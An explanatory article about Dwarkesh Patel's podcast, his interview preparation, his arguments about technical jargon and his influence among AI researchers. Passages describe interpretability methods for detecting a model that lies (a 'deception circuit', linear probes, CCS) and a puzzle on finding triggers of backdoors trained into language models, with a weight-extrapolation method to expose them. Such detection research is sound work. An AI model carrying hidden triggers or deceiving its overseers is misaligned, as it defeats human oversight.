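# Dwarkesh Patel's expert-level interviews on AI

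## The Dwarkesh Podcast and how its host prepares for AI interviews

Dwarkesh Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a long-form interview show about artificial intelligence, science and history. He started it in 2020 as a computer science student at the University of Texas at Austin and called it The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century dinner club in Birmingham. His first guest was the economist Bryan Caplan. In *The future belongs to those who prepare like Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), a profile published by the financial technology company Mercury, Patel recalled that he had written to Caplan to praise one of his books, got a reply, and invited him onto a podcast that did not yet have a name. The show had only a few hundred listeners around the time Patel finished his degree at the end of 2021. One of them, Anil Varanasi, gave him $10,000 to work on it full time for six months. Even so, Patel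 writes in *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update*, an undated post from about August 2024, that for two years he was always about two months away from quitting.

Moving to San Francisco led Patel to cover AI more. He said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from March 2025, that he would probably not cover the subject as much if he lived elsewhere. He has interviewed the heads of AI labs (the companies that train the most capable models), including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy. Historians, economists and biologists still appear, and his most popular guest by far is Sarah Paine, a historian who taught at the US Naval War College. In 2025 he and Gavin Leech published *The Scaling Era*, a book that arranges excerpts from the AI interviews by topic and defines technical terms in the margin. In a 2026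 episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, three working researchers discussed AI that builds better AI.

One claim about the show is that the technical level of its conversations explains its standing among AI researchers. That level depends on expert-level questions, which assume knowledge of a field's vocabulary and known results and concern a point its specialists find open or hard. Patel is not a researcher, so he has to learn enough to ask them, and he has described several times how he does this. There is little outside confirmation of his account. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, a guest in 2024, says that Patel "prepared thoroughly" and, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, calls Patel's work the best around, but a guest doesn't see the days of preparation behind the questions.

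### Finding out what to read

Patel (2026) describes his process most fully in *How I prep for interviews*, an essay from March 2026. He starts by asking what he should read and whom he should talk to. When the guest is a historian or a scientist, this is slow but simple. He looks at the guest's CV, reads the books and papers, and writes down questions as he goes.

AI interviews are harder to prepare for because the topics that interest Patel most have no introductory textbook. He gives the example of Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded a lab called Safe Superintelligence. Patel points out that if he knew what the lab was working on, he would know what to read, but he would also have less reason to hold the interview. So he has to assemble a curriculum from whatever might be relevant. He told Mercury that before he interviewed Hassabis, he had probably read most of DeepMind's papers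 from the previous couple of years and had talked to a dozen AI researchers.

Patel also gets help choosing what to read. In 2024 three friends were tutoring him, Basil Halperin in economics, Kevin Kiningham in hardware and Adam Scherlis in physics, and he valued their reading lists as much as their lessons. A specialist can quickly point out the papers that matter, which is hard for someone teaching himself a subject to work out. In January 2026, in *Hiring scouts to help me find guests*, Patel offered $100 an hour to graduate students and postdocs who would propose guests in their own fields and put together curricula for him.

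When nobody has written a curriculum for a subject, Patel puts together his own. The clearest example is his preparation for the interview with Elon Musk that he and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, recorded in early 2026. Musk wanted to put data centres in orbit. Patel read papers about radiators and orbits, built a spreadsheet, and questioned AI models and half a dozen people who knew the business. He then turned his notes into a post, *Notes on Space GPUs*, in which he shows his arithmetic. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation.) The post and the episode are both dated 5 February 2026 on the home page of the Dwarkesh Podcast.

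The post's central estimate is how much computing power one rocket can lift. Every watt of computing in orbit needs roughly a watt of solar panel to supply it and a watt of radiator to get rid of the heat. Patel assumes that panels deliver 200 watts per kilogram, radiators shed 320 and computers draw 1,452. One watt of computing then needs 1/200 + 1/320 + 1/1,452 kilograms of hardware, or about 8.8 grams, which is equivalent to about 113 watts per kilogram. He sets aside a quarter of the satellite's mass for the chassis, which reduces the figure to 85 watts per kilogram. A Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would carry 150 tonnes if it meets Musk's target, so each launch would put up nearly 13 megawatts. Patel rounds this down to 10. At that rate, 100 gigawatts takes 10,000 launches, and SpaceX would have to launch more than once an hour to do it in a year.

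He put the result to Musk, who answered that 20 or 30 ships could manage it if each flew again after about 30 hours. Patel took another question from a paper on Meta's Llama 3 model. Meta had reported a failure about every three hours in a cluster of 16,000 GPUs. On Earth a technician replaces the dead chip, and Patel asked who would do that in orbit. Musk replied that faulty chips mostly fail early, so SpaceX could run chips on the ground first to weed out the faulty ones. In both cases, a number from Patel's preparation gave Musk something more definite to answer than a general question about whether orbital data centres are realistic.

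Patel tells readers to assume that all of his numbers are wrong and says an expert would need a week to properly evaluate what he covers in each paragraph. One reader objected that he had compared electricity costs when the real constraint was land, since each additional solar site is harder to get permits for than the last. The objection somewhat weakens the cost comparison, but Patel had also argued that a terawatt of solar power would take up only about 1% of the United States. He returned to the subject in a later episode, in which his roommate, Dylan Patel, taught him about semiconductors. One segment is titled "Space GPUs aren't happening this decade".

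### The gap before the Sutton interview

Someone can read about a subject for days without understanding the basics. The best example in the March 2026 essay is Patel's preparation to interview Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. Patel admits that several days in, he noticed he did not understand how reinforcement learning could train a neural network at all.

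His difficulty was real. A neural network contains a great many adjustable numbers called weights. In ordinary training, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The loss is a known function of the output, and the output is a known function of the weights, so an algorithm called backpropagation can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. But a reward comes from the environment, for example from the score in a game, and the network contains no formula for the game, so there seems to be nothing to differentiate.

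Patel does not give the answer in his essay. A standard one is the policy gradient, a family of methods whose invention he credited to Sutton in the first minute of the interview (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*). The network puts out a probability for each action, and the program draws an action at random according to those probabilities. Write π(a) for the probability of action a, R(a) for its reward and θ for the weights. The expected reward is then

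J(θ) = Σ π(a) R(a).

A change in the weights alters the probabilities and leaves R(a), the payment for a given action, as it was. The slope of J is therefore Σ R(a) ∇π(a), and since ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a)/π(a), it can also take the form

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a).

This is an average over the actions that the network itself takes. The program can estimate it by acting, seeing what reward arrives, and applying the rule

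θ ← θ + α R(a) ∇log π(a),

where α is the step size.

An example with two actions, A and B, and one weight, θ, shows how the rule works. The probability of A is sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so A and B each have a probability of 0.50. The program draws A and receives a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability of A is 1 − sigmoid(θ), which is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of A rises to about 0.62. If the program draws A again and gets the same reward, the gradient is about 0.38, and the probability rises to about 0.71. If the program had drawn B first and received no reward, the weight would not have changed, because the rule multiplies the gradient by the reward.

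The rule also gives the right answer on average. If A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, the expected reward is sigmoid(θ), whose slope at θ = 0 is 0.25. Half the time the program draws A and moves the weight by 0.5, and the other half it draws B and leaves the weight unchanged, so the average move is also 0.25. This doesn't require differentiating the environment. A full-sized network still uses backpropagation, but to compute how each weight affects the log-probability of the action the network took. The environment supplies a single number that scales the whole adjustment.

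The drawback is that individual updates are noisy. Suppose both actions give a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The average update is zero, as it should be, but each draw still moves the weight by 0.5 in one direction or the other. Practitioners reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline such as the average reward, which here makes every update zero. The noise gets much worse when there are many actions between a decision and its reward, which is one reason reinforcement learning can need so many trials.

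Patel had spent days reading about Sutton's field without learning the mechanism behind one of Sutton's best-known contributions, but he noticed the gap before the recording. In the episode he asked Sutton why reinforcement learning on top of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would not be a productive direction, given that such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In asking this, he assumed that a reward can reshape a language model's weights. The question does not prove that the extra study helped, since a less careful interviewer could have picked it up from AI researchers online. Patel also says on the episode page, though in a sponsor's advertisement, that Google's Gemini Deep Research helped him trace the field from early policy gradients to current methods, which fits the essay's account.

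### Keeping what he learns

Looking back at old interviews, Patel finds it "kind of tragic" how much he once knew and has since forgotten. His main remedy is spaced repetition, which means reviewing flashcards at growing intervals. He uses the programs Anki and Mochi, and took up the practice under the influence of the researcher Andy Matuschak, another guest. In *AMA*, he describes a benefit more immediate than remembering things for years. Without the cards, he says, studying a hard subject is like a military campaign in which the general takes a hill, retreats, and has to take it again the next day.

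Patel uses AI models for part of this work. In an interview with Dan Shipper for the online publication Every (2024), he said he had pasted Matuschak's advice on writing good flashcards into Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked it to write the cards. He also loads a guest's books and papers into Claude and argues with it about them, partly to learn whether he has found a blind spot in the guest's thinking or is simply confused, since the two feel the same to him. If Claude can resolve his objection from the guest's own papers, he was probably confused, but otherwise he may have a question for the guest. Before interviewing the geneticist David Reich, he took Claude's failure to give a good answer as a reason to ask Reich.

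That test can rule out a question but can't show that it is a good one. A good answer from the model can save a guest from a tedious question, but a bad answer may mean that the question is badly worded, or that the model of July 2024 knew little about ancient DNA. The test also rules out more questions as the models improve. By 2026 Patel was describing a more ordinary use, long exchanges in which he asks a model why something is true, what to read about it, or what a confusing paragraph means. He spends much of his day confused about things that experts would call basic, and a few times a week something starts to make sense.

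Once he knows enough, he tries to write a "hot take", an opinion of his own that ties the evidence together, and either publishes it or explains it to a friend. He considers building the thing an even better exercise. He can do this with an AI researcher's algorithms by programming them himself, and he told Mercury that he had implemented a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, before he interviewed Sutskever. Writing the code exposes gaps in understanding that a reader could miss in a description of how a transformer weighs the words in its input, because a program with a missing step will fail or give nonsense. Where he cannot build anything, he uses a spreadsheet or a blog post, which he considers a lossier substitute.

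Patel's own writing may help the show more than his reading does. In the 2024 update he judged that the AI interviews he did after publishing an essay on scaling, or whether larger models and more data will keep producing better AI, were "far better" than the earlier ones. He wondered whether he should spend the two weeks writing his own answer to the most interesting question in the guest's field and ask the guest to demolish it, instead of reading piles of possibly relevant material in the hope that questions would come. He was judging his own work, however, and by then he also had more practice and knew more researchers. He has kept writing essays. In November 2026 he published one on why he expects superintelligence by 2030, then went through readers' criticisms of it in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which he recorded with his general manager, Max Farrens.

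### What the time goes on

His figures for preparation time vary. He spent a week preparing for Caplan in 2020. In February 2024 he said he spent a week or two, and "weeks and weeks" for Hassabis. The update later that year gives two weeks for every guest, and the *AMA* of March 2025 gives one to two. The March 2026 essay gives about a week, although near the end he writes of persisting for "a week or two".

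A week of preparation in 2026 may include as many hours of study as two weeks did in 2024, though Patel has not published a count. In 2024, less than half of the tasks on his weekly list involved reading or writing. The rest were selling and recording advertisements (more than a day's work for each one), checking edits, arranging shoots and answering email. He thought at the time that if somebody took over all this work, he could record two episodes a week, or one if he also wanted to write. He has since hired a general manager and advertised for scouts. Some of his preparation also happens well before the week of an interview, since he believes that a good episode owes much to what he was reading six months earlier. For example, he had read military history for months before he asked on Twitter whom to interview about the Second World War and somebody recommended Paine.

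Because preparation takes so long, Patel chooses guests by asking himself whether he would learn a lot from one or two weeks of reading everything they have written. By that standard he turns down most of the influential people who ask to come on. He can do so because his audience figures show little preference for famous names. According to the advertisement for scouts, he also wants deep experts who will speculate beyond their own research. He values Karpathy as an expert in a fast-moving field who has no stake in a particular company or approach. Patel also considers age, since several scholars he had hoped to interview died before he wrote to them. In 2024 he reminded himself to get to the biographer Robert Caro, and he interviewed him two years later, when Caro was 91 (Patel (2026), in *Robert Caro*).

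In Mercury, Patel says that most of his preparation never comes up in the interview. He accepts the wasted effort because he cannot tell in advance which reading will be useful. He thinks his advantage in a crowded field is that he will spend a week preparing where other podcasters spend a day, though the one-day figure is his own impression.

Patel also sets himself a lower standard than "expert-level" might suggest. In 2024 he said he aimed to cover the most useful part of an undergraduate course in the guest's subject. In *AMA* he spoke with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers and friends who give him ideas. When Douglas asked how he learns a new field, Patel said that he only has to ask questions, and that learning a field well enough to practise it is much harder. Unlike a researcher, he does not have to produce answers and defend them, but he needs to know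 which answers the field already has, so that he does not spend the guest's time on those, and to follow a reply closely enough to notice when it doesn't answer the question.

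## Asking technical questions without stopping to explain

A host who has studied a field for two weeks can choose whether to ask technical questions or beginners' ones. Patel says he prefers to talk to specialists as he would in private and leave listeners to keep up. He expects listeners to pick up the subject by hearing specialists talk at their own level without pausing to explain, which he calls immersion learning.

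Patel put the audience second even before he formed this view. In February 2024 he told Mercury about the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that people write programs for other people to read, and only incidentally for computers to run. Patel said podcasts work the same way. He makes them to learn from the guest, "and only incidentally for the audience". If that is the purpose, a host who has just spent two weeks on the basics has little reason to ask the guest to explain them.

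### The episode he thought would be too technical

Patel's case against explaining comes mostly from one 2024 episode, a conversation of more than three hours with Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic. Bricken works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. After the recording, Patel told them it was his favourite episode so far but might be too technical for most people. It went viral and became more popular than the previous two episodes, which featured famous CEOs.

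Patel attributes this partly to the three of them being good friends, which showed. He also thinks people want to hear the conversation he would actually have with his guests at dinner. His instinct had been to have guests explain things for the audience before going deeper. After this episode he decided that immersion learning is very effective and much more fun, and that stopping to explain is "annoying and patronizing".

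His post gives no audience figures. In *AMA*, Patel ranked his most popular guests from memory, with Paine and Reich first. He put Douglas and Bricken below Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella but above the heads of AI labs. Patel had feared that the technical talk would keep people away. It clearly didn't, but it is harder to tell whether it attracted them.

A bigger problem with using this episode as evidence is that it is full of explanations. In the transcript, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, Patel stops eight times to explain something to the audience or have a guest do it. The explanations cover, among other things, how researchers score a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries, and how a model's permanent weights differ from its activations, the numbers it computes during a single run. At one point he says he "forgot there's an audience" and goes back to explain curriculum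 learning, in which a model trains on easier material first. He begins another explanation with "To dumb it down". Core Memory's *Dwarkesh Patel Wants People to Learn Things*, the page for an interview with him, praises Patel because he "refuses to dumb things down for any audience". That fairly describes his general manner, but not everything he did in his best-known technical episode.

So what succeeded was a very technical conversation with eight stops in it. Nobody knows how a version without the stops would have done.

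At least one stop to explain helped Patel himself. When Bricken mentioned superposition, Patel asked him to explain it for the audience. Bricken said that when the data contain a huge number of features that each appear only rarely, a network learns to pack in more of them than it seems to have room for. A single neuron may then respond to Chinese text, fish, trees and the full stops in web addresses. Bricken argued that this happens because models are underparameterized, or too small for everything they have to represent. Patel began his next question from the opposite premise, that they are overparameterized, and Bricken corrected him. Without the explanation, the misunderstanding might have gone unnoticed.

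Patel also asks for explanations because he needs them. When Bricken mentions V2, Patel asks what it is and learns that it's the next stage of visual processing in the brain after V1. Listeners get a definition without being talked down to.

### What a simpler question would have missed

Late in the episode, Patel asked four times, in general terms, how Bricken's research could help decide whether a much more capable future model, which they called GPT-7, was safe to release. Bricken first said they would have the model do as much safety work as possible, then mentioned Anthropic's policy on scaling, then said interpretability needed a lot more progress. The fourth time, he said that ideally they would find a "deception circuit", a part of the network that becomes active when the model knows it is not telling the whole truth.

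Patel then asked an expert-level question: "Why can't you just do a linear probe like Collin Burns did?"

To follow this, a listener needs to know that a model's activations at any point form a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads this list. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where w and b are numbers learned from examples and p is, say, the probability that a statement is true. Geometrically, the probe looks for one direction in the space of activations that separates true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues had described a way to find such a direction in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Patel was asking why Anthropic needed an elaborate new method when a cheap one already existed.

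A simplified version would be "How could you tell if an AI was lying to you?" Bricken had more or less answered that already, with the deception circuit. The question about probes got him to compare his method with a rival. He said that Burns's method, known as CCS, was not replicating well, and that in a space with so many dimensions it is easy to pick up the wrong direction. Patel objected that Bricken would have to label his features too. Bricken replied that the labels come afterwards. His method, dictionary learning, expands the activations into a longer list, f, and then reconstructs them from it, with a penalty for using many entries of f at once. In a standard form, it minimizes

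‖h − Df‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where D turns f back into activations and λ sets the size of the penalty. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or deception. Researchers look at the resulting features later and try to work out what each one stands for.

Patel returned to his objection a few minutes later. To say that a feature stands for deception, you need examples that somebody has labelled as deceptive, so bad labels would spoil this method as well. Bricken partly conceded the point. He said they would ideally train on the whole range of data, but if cost forced them to narrow it, they would use data like those for fitting a probe. He still claimed that his method has the advantage of finding many directions, while a probe finds only one. Bricken had not said all this in his four previous chances to do so, though he might have volunteered it in reply to a simpler question.

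Between the objection and the concession, Patel stopped to explain linear probes to the audience, and got Burns's version wrong. He said, warning that he only vaguely remembered the paper, that you train a classifier on whether the model's answer was a lie. That is how an ordinary probe works. CCS does not use labels of this kind. It takes a statement, x⁺, and its negation, x⁻, and trains the probe to minimize

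[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning one half to both. So CCS, like Bricken's dictionary learning, trains without labels, although CCS looks for one particular thing and dictionary learning does not. A listener who relied on Patel's aside would have missed this. Improvised explanations can be wrong, and they also interrupt the conversation.

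The September 2026 discussion opened with a question that contains much less jargon. Patel asked John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who all work at AI companies, to imagine that it is 2036 and billions of superintelligences have not transformed the world, and to give the most likely technical reason. He ruled out wars, political shocks and a ban on AI.

Anyone can understand the words. But the question takes for granted that such a transformation is likely enough for its absence to need explaining, and that everyone present already knows the political reasons it might not happen. The simplified version is "Will we have superintelligence by 2036?", to which a guest could reply with a date, or say that it depends on governments. Patel's version made the guests look for the best technical case against rapid progress:

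- Millidge said that AI might become extremely good at everything people can put into a benchmark or a training environment, yet still not carry that ability over to the real world. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization.
- Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to seem dumb after a month or so. A model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the work gets held up wherever the model is weakest.
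- O'Neill asked how far today's recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. He compared AI with Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. As the journalist Zhang Yaqi, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), summarizes the argument, that smooth curve depended on many separate breakthroughs, and today's AI may not be able to make the next one.

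Patel had done his own research on another question in the discussion, how much of AI's progress comes from data. Three days earlier, Patel and Han (2026) had published *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which reports an experiment on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a language model's training. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tested, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. With those numbers, a host can ask a specialist whether the gains would hold for models as large as a real lab's, which is more useful than asking whether data matter.

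### Specific questions and technical ones

The 2036 question and a 2026 log by Gwern Branwen both suggest that jargon is not what makes a question good. In the log, *10 Questions for Joseph Henrich*, Branwen tried to get AI models to write questions for Henrich, an anthropologist whom Patel interviewed in 2025. He told them that a good question suits only that guest, has not been covered in past interviews, and can be answered with more than a "no comment". He also had them imagine three possible answers to each question and a follow-up to each answer.

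One early question, about the luckiest event in Henrich's career, would suit almost any guest. Others were about his work but easy to evade. Henrich argues that the medieval Church made Western Europeans more individualistic by forbidding marriage between cousins. The genetic evidence does not always show a clear drop in inbreeding, so one model wrote a question about whether we are missing something subtle or whether the evidence might limit his claim. He could reply that it is a bit of both. In the final revision, by GPT-5.5 Pro, the question is which part of the theory (mating, inheritance, household formation, landholding or the psychology of norms) would survive if ancient DNA showed no sharp break. To answer, Henrich would have to say what his theory depends on. It is reasonable to guess that this question would have got more out of him, but the log has none of his answers.

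Neither of Patel's two questions does especially well on Branwen's first test. He could have asked many interpretability researchers the one about probes, and nearly anyone in AI the one about 2036. But like the better Henrich question, both rule out the easy answer. A host can do this in plain English, as long as he knows what the easy answer is.

### Do listeners learn by immersion?

The first objections came from Patel's own readers. In the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, one reader strongly disagreed that the explanations were patronizing. This reader often had no time to pause and look things up, and liked hearing how experts describe the basics. Another agreed that immersion learning is underrated, but thought the Douglas and Bricken episode simply had more interesting content than the one with Zuckerberg and would have been among the best even if it had stopped to explain more.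 Both readers cared enough about the show to comment on a post about how it is made, so their comments don't represent listeners who gave up after ten minutes.

Research on teaching suggests that both Patel and the first reader could be right, because they are different kinds of learner. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga et al., 2003) reviews experiments in which guidance that helped beginners stopped helping, or did harm, as people learned more. In one series, trainees studying electrical circuits at first learned more from diagrams that included explanatory text, but with more experience they did better with the diagram alone. The usual explanation is that working memory is small. Beginners need the text to make sense of the diagram, but for someone who already understands it, reading the text takes up attention and adds nothing.

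*A Cornerstone of Adaptivity* (Tetzlaff et al., 2025) combined 60 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. Learners who knew little did about half a standard deviation better with more help, while those who knew a lot did about 0.4 standard deviations better with less. If this carries over to podcasts, AI researchers should get more from a conversation that doesn't stop to explain, and newcomers should get less. Patel's preparation puts him closer to the researchers, which may be why the explanations annoy him. But these experiments tested people on material they had been assigned to study, and a twenty-second aside in a three-hour conversation is much less guidance than the participants received.

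Experiments on jargon measure the public's reaction more directly. Hillary Shulman and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, had 650 adults read short paragraphs online about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Some read versions full of jargon, and others read the same information in ordinary words. The jargon made the paragraphs harder to process, and people who read it said they were less interested in science and felt less informed about it. Half of the jargon group could hover over a difficult term to see a definition in the same ordinary words, but this made almost no difference.

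In *Jargon as a Barrier to Effective Science Communication* (2019), Bullock and colleagues, from the same research group, found that the extra difficulty also made people more resistant to persuasion and less willing to support the technologies.

This is evidence against the idea that unexplained technical talk will win over the general public, but it is weaker evidence about Patel's listeners. Shulman's participants read assigned texts and reported how they felt, and the study did not measure what people would learn from hours of listening. People who choose a three-hour episode about language models probably mind unfamiliar words less than most. No experiment yet seems to have compared the same interview with and without explanations, so when Patel calls immersion "super effective", he is mostly reporting what works for him.

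### Where the explanations went

Patel's shows now come with a lot of explanation, much of it outside the conversation. The page for the 2024 episode had a transcript with links to the papers he and his guests mentioned, to help people follow along. In the September 2026 discussion, Millidge mentioned Moravec's paradox, the sim-to-real gap and continual learning in his first answer, and Patel did not stop him to define any of them. The transcript links all three to explanations and even links "transformer" to an encyclopedia article.

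Patel recalls that after the Douglas and Bricken episode, several people independently wrote blog posts and made flashcards about concepts that the three of them had "kind of passed over". This is the best sign that immersion worked for some listeners, although they then stopped to study. It also shows that the conversation had left gaps worth filling. The margin notes in *The Scaling Era* fill similar gaps, even explaining what a parameter is. Patel thinks the notes improved the conversations, and Douglas joked that his parents would finally understand his job.

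Notes and links suit a mixed audience because experts can ignore them, whereas everyone has to sit through a spoken aside. They also fit Patel's 2024 view, since they don't interrupt the conversation. But they closely resemble the pop-up definitions that did so little for Shulman's readers. They probably help people who are already determined to understand, and do much less for someone deciding whether to keep listening.

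Sometimes Patel puts the background into the question. In his 2024 interview with Schulman, he said that models could work coherently for about five minutes, and that people wanted them to do tasks that take a human an hour, then a week, then a month. He asked whether each step would take ten times as much computing power, as the scaling laws for pretraining might suggest. The question gives newcomers most of what they need to follow the answer, and Schulman did not have to wait through a definition.

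The 2026 blackboard lectures are a bigger change. A guest builds a subject up from the basics, as Reiner Pope did with chips. In the 2024 episode, Douglas had thanked Pope, among others, for teaching him when he arrived at Google. The lectures conflict with the broader idea that people should learn a technical subject by overhearing experts, though not with Patel's complaint about interruptions, since there is no specialist conversation to interrupt.

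## Does the technical level explain the show's influence on AI researchers?

The idea that technical conversation has given the show its standing in AI combines three claims:

1. AI researchers listen to the show.
2. It affects what they think, discuss or do.
3. It has this effect because of its technical level.

Press coverage mostly makes claims about AI researchers listening to the show, not about its influence on them. TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), an entry in the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, calls the show vital listening for people who work on the technology. The same sentence mentions Patel's thorough and technical treatment of the subject, but TIME doesn't argue that one causes the other. Patel credits preparation for the show's success in general. Comparing himself with Lex Fridman and other popular hosts, he told Mercury that sometimes it doesn't feel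 like they're trying. A well-prepared interview need not be technical, though, and neither he nor TIME claims that the technical level explains the show's influence on researchers.

### Who listens

There seems to be no survey of which podcasts AI researchers or engineers listen to, so the evidence is indirect. The Economist called Patel "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster" in 2025, but this was in the blurb for *Dwarkesh Patel*, an episode with him as the guest, and Silicon Valley has far more programmers, founders and investors than AI researchers. Andrew Marantz wrote in The New Yorker in 2024 that the show is to AI "doomers", people who fear that AI will end in catastrophe, what Joe Rogan's podcast is to fans of jujitsu. Some doomers are researchers, but many are not. TIME mentions people who build AI, but gives no figures.

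Advertisers pay to reach particular people, so their choices are more informative. In early 2025, Scale AI, which sells training data to AI labs, ran advertisements in the *Dwarkesh Podcast* show notes addressed to "an AI researcher or engineer". One of them ran with Joseph Henrich's interview about cultural evolution. With Sarah Paine's lectures that winter, one of which was about Mao, Scale instead advertised its work for the US government, including an AI model for the military. So Scale apparently expected some AI researchers to listen to Henrich and some soldiers or officials to listen to Paine. Meter, a network company, said on the show that it was recruiting AI researchers, but this is weaker evidence because its co-founder, Anil Varanasi, was Patel's early patron. In August 2026 the trading firm Jane Street advertised machine-learning internships to Patel's audience (Patel, in the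 notes to an episode with the chip analyst Dylan Patel).

Jane Street had also given listeners a puzzle. As Patel described it in April 2026, the firm spent about 20,000 hours of GPU time training backdoors into three language models and challenged his audience to find the triggers. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Some entrants compared each model with the version from before this training and then extrapolated the difference. If θ₀ stands for the weights before the training and θ₁ for the weights after it, one way to do this is to build a new model with weights

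θ = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀),

where α is greater than 1. This exaggerates whatever the training changed, so a backdoor that was hard to notice may start to show. Nobody solved all three models. Still, anyone who thought of this method knows a good deal about how language models work, and at least a few such people took up a puzzle from the show. Patel doesn't say how many entered, and some may have heard about it elsewhere.

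Researchers also come on the show, and some return. John Schulman appeared in 2024 and 2026, and Dylan Patel is a regular guest. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed OpenAI researcher Noam Brown the week after the company announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*). But appearing on the show doesn't prove that a guest listens to it, since guests may come to recruit staff, reach investors or publicize a result.

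Branwen is unusually open about why he agreed to be interviewed. He respected Patel's work and wanted to help him, but he had also already met Patel at a private conference and liked him. He wanted to put his small part in the history of AI scaling on the record, and he hoped to satisfy the people who kept telling him to go on a podcast.

According to Mercury, the episode with Dario Amodei is part of the congressional record. Mercury gives no date or hearing, so the claim is hard to check and should count as unconfirmed. If true, it would be evidence mainly about Congress rather than researchers.

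All this makes it likely that a fair number of AI researchers listen, but doesn't say what share of them do.

### Does the show change what they think?

The best-documented effect of any episode is on Branwen's own life. The title of his interview mentioned that he lived on $12,000 a year, and the interview ended with a call for donations. Over the next few years he received a six-figure sum and many offers of short-term housing, and he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area sooner than he had planned. The show clearly changed what some people did, but Branwen doesn't say how many of the donors were AI researchers, and the donors may have responded more to his circumstances than to anything he said about scaling.

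Episodes also give people in the field something to argue about. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through Patel's interview with Christiano, a safety researcher, point by point. But Christiano had also made the same case in three public lectures, so it is hard to say how much of the discussion came from the podcast.

In November 2026, Patel called himself one of the main people who had argued, for a year and a half, that AI models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. He did argue this, and researchers do discuss it. But they were working on models that keep learning long before he took up the subject, and he gives no example of a researcher whose mind he changed.

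Researchers also influence the show. In *AMA*, Patel told Douglas and Bricken that all the podcast's output comes from them and a couple of other people "feeding me ideas and nudges", partly in a group chat. He also said that he had changed his mind that week about some fundamental questions, including whether AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, after talking to people at the research group Epoch AI. If researchers hear on the show what they have been telling its host, it will sound close to their own thinking without having changed it. The podcast can still carry an idea from one company's researchers to another's, and Douglas remarked that writing can be valuable without a new insight if it gives people a clean way to express what they already half know.

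### Shorts, friends and good timing

Patel's explanations in *AMA* for the show's growth have little to do with its technical level. He estimated that YouTube Shorts had brought "at least half the growth". He found some of his editors through a competition to make clips, and one of them had worked for a MrBeast YouTube channel. A year earlier, Mercury had called the growth "completely organic". That may be right if it means Patel didn't pay for promotion, but he worked hard on distribution, which he thinks other podcasters neglect.

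Most expert-level exchanges are too long for a clip, so Shorts count against the idea that technical talk built the audience. They are less of a problem for the claim that it explains the show's influence on researchers, who have other ways to find episodes. Someone at Anthropic, for example, can hear about an episode from a colleague who was the guest. Patel also believes that influence doesn't depend on building an audience over years. His example is *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's long 2024 essay on the approach of superintelligence. Patel said that literally everybody who matters will read something that good, and Douglas remembered people discussing the essay at every event in San Francisco for a week.

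Friendship is a more serious rival explanation. Patel said the most important thing is that the podcast is good enough for him to meet people like Douglas and Bricken, who become friends and teach him things, which improves the next episode. He called this the main "flywheel". It works outside AI too. One blog post about China got him a network of people who know the country. By September 2026 he could bring together Schulman and two other guests for a discussion, introducing them as some of "the most insightful AI researchers I know". His general manager is Bricken's childhood best friend.

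A host's friendships with AI researchers could explain both the show's questions and its audience. Friends in the field can tell a host which questions are open, and they and their colleagues are also likely to listen. Statisticians call this confounding. In a hypothetical group of 100 shows, 50 hosts have many friends who are AI researchers, and 40 of those hosts make technical shows. Only 10 of the other 50 hosts do. Researchers follow 80% of the shows made by people they know and 20% of the rest, regardless of technical level. They therefore follow 34 of the 50 technical shows (32 plus 2) and 16 of the 50 others (8 plus 8). Technical shows would seem more than twice as likely to attract researchers, even though the technical level has no effect in this example.

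However, good questions may have helped Patel make friends in the field. If so, they deserve some of the credit for what those friends later did for the show, and a comparison of equally well-connected hosts would leave out that contribution. His first episode fits this account. In a New York Times profile that Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh!* (2026) quotes, Bryan Caplan recalled that Patel had "his own close-reading questions" rather than repeating everyone else's. Caplan then helped him get interviews with Tyler Cowen and other economists at George Mason University, and Cowen's grant programme, Emergent Ventures, later supported him. Varanasi was a former student of Caplan's.

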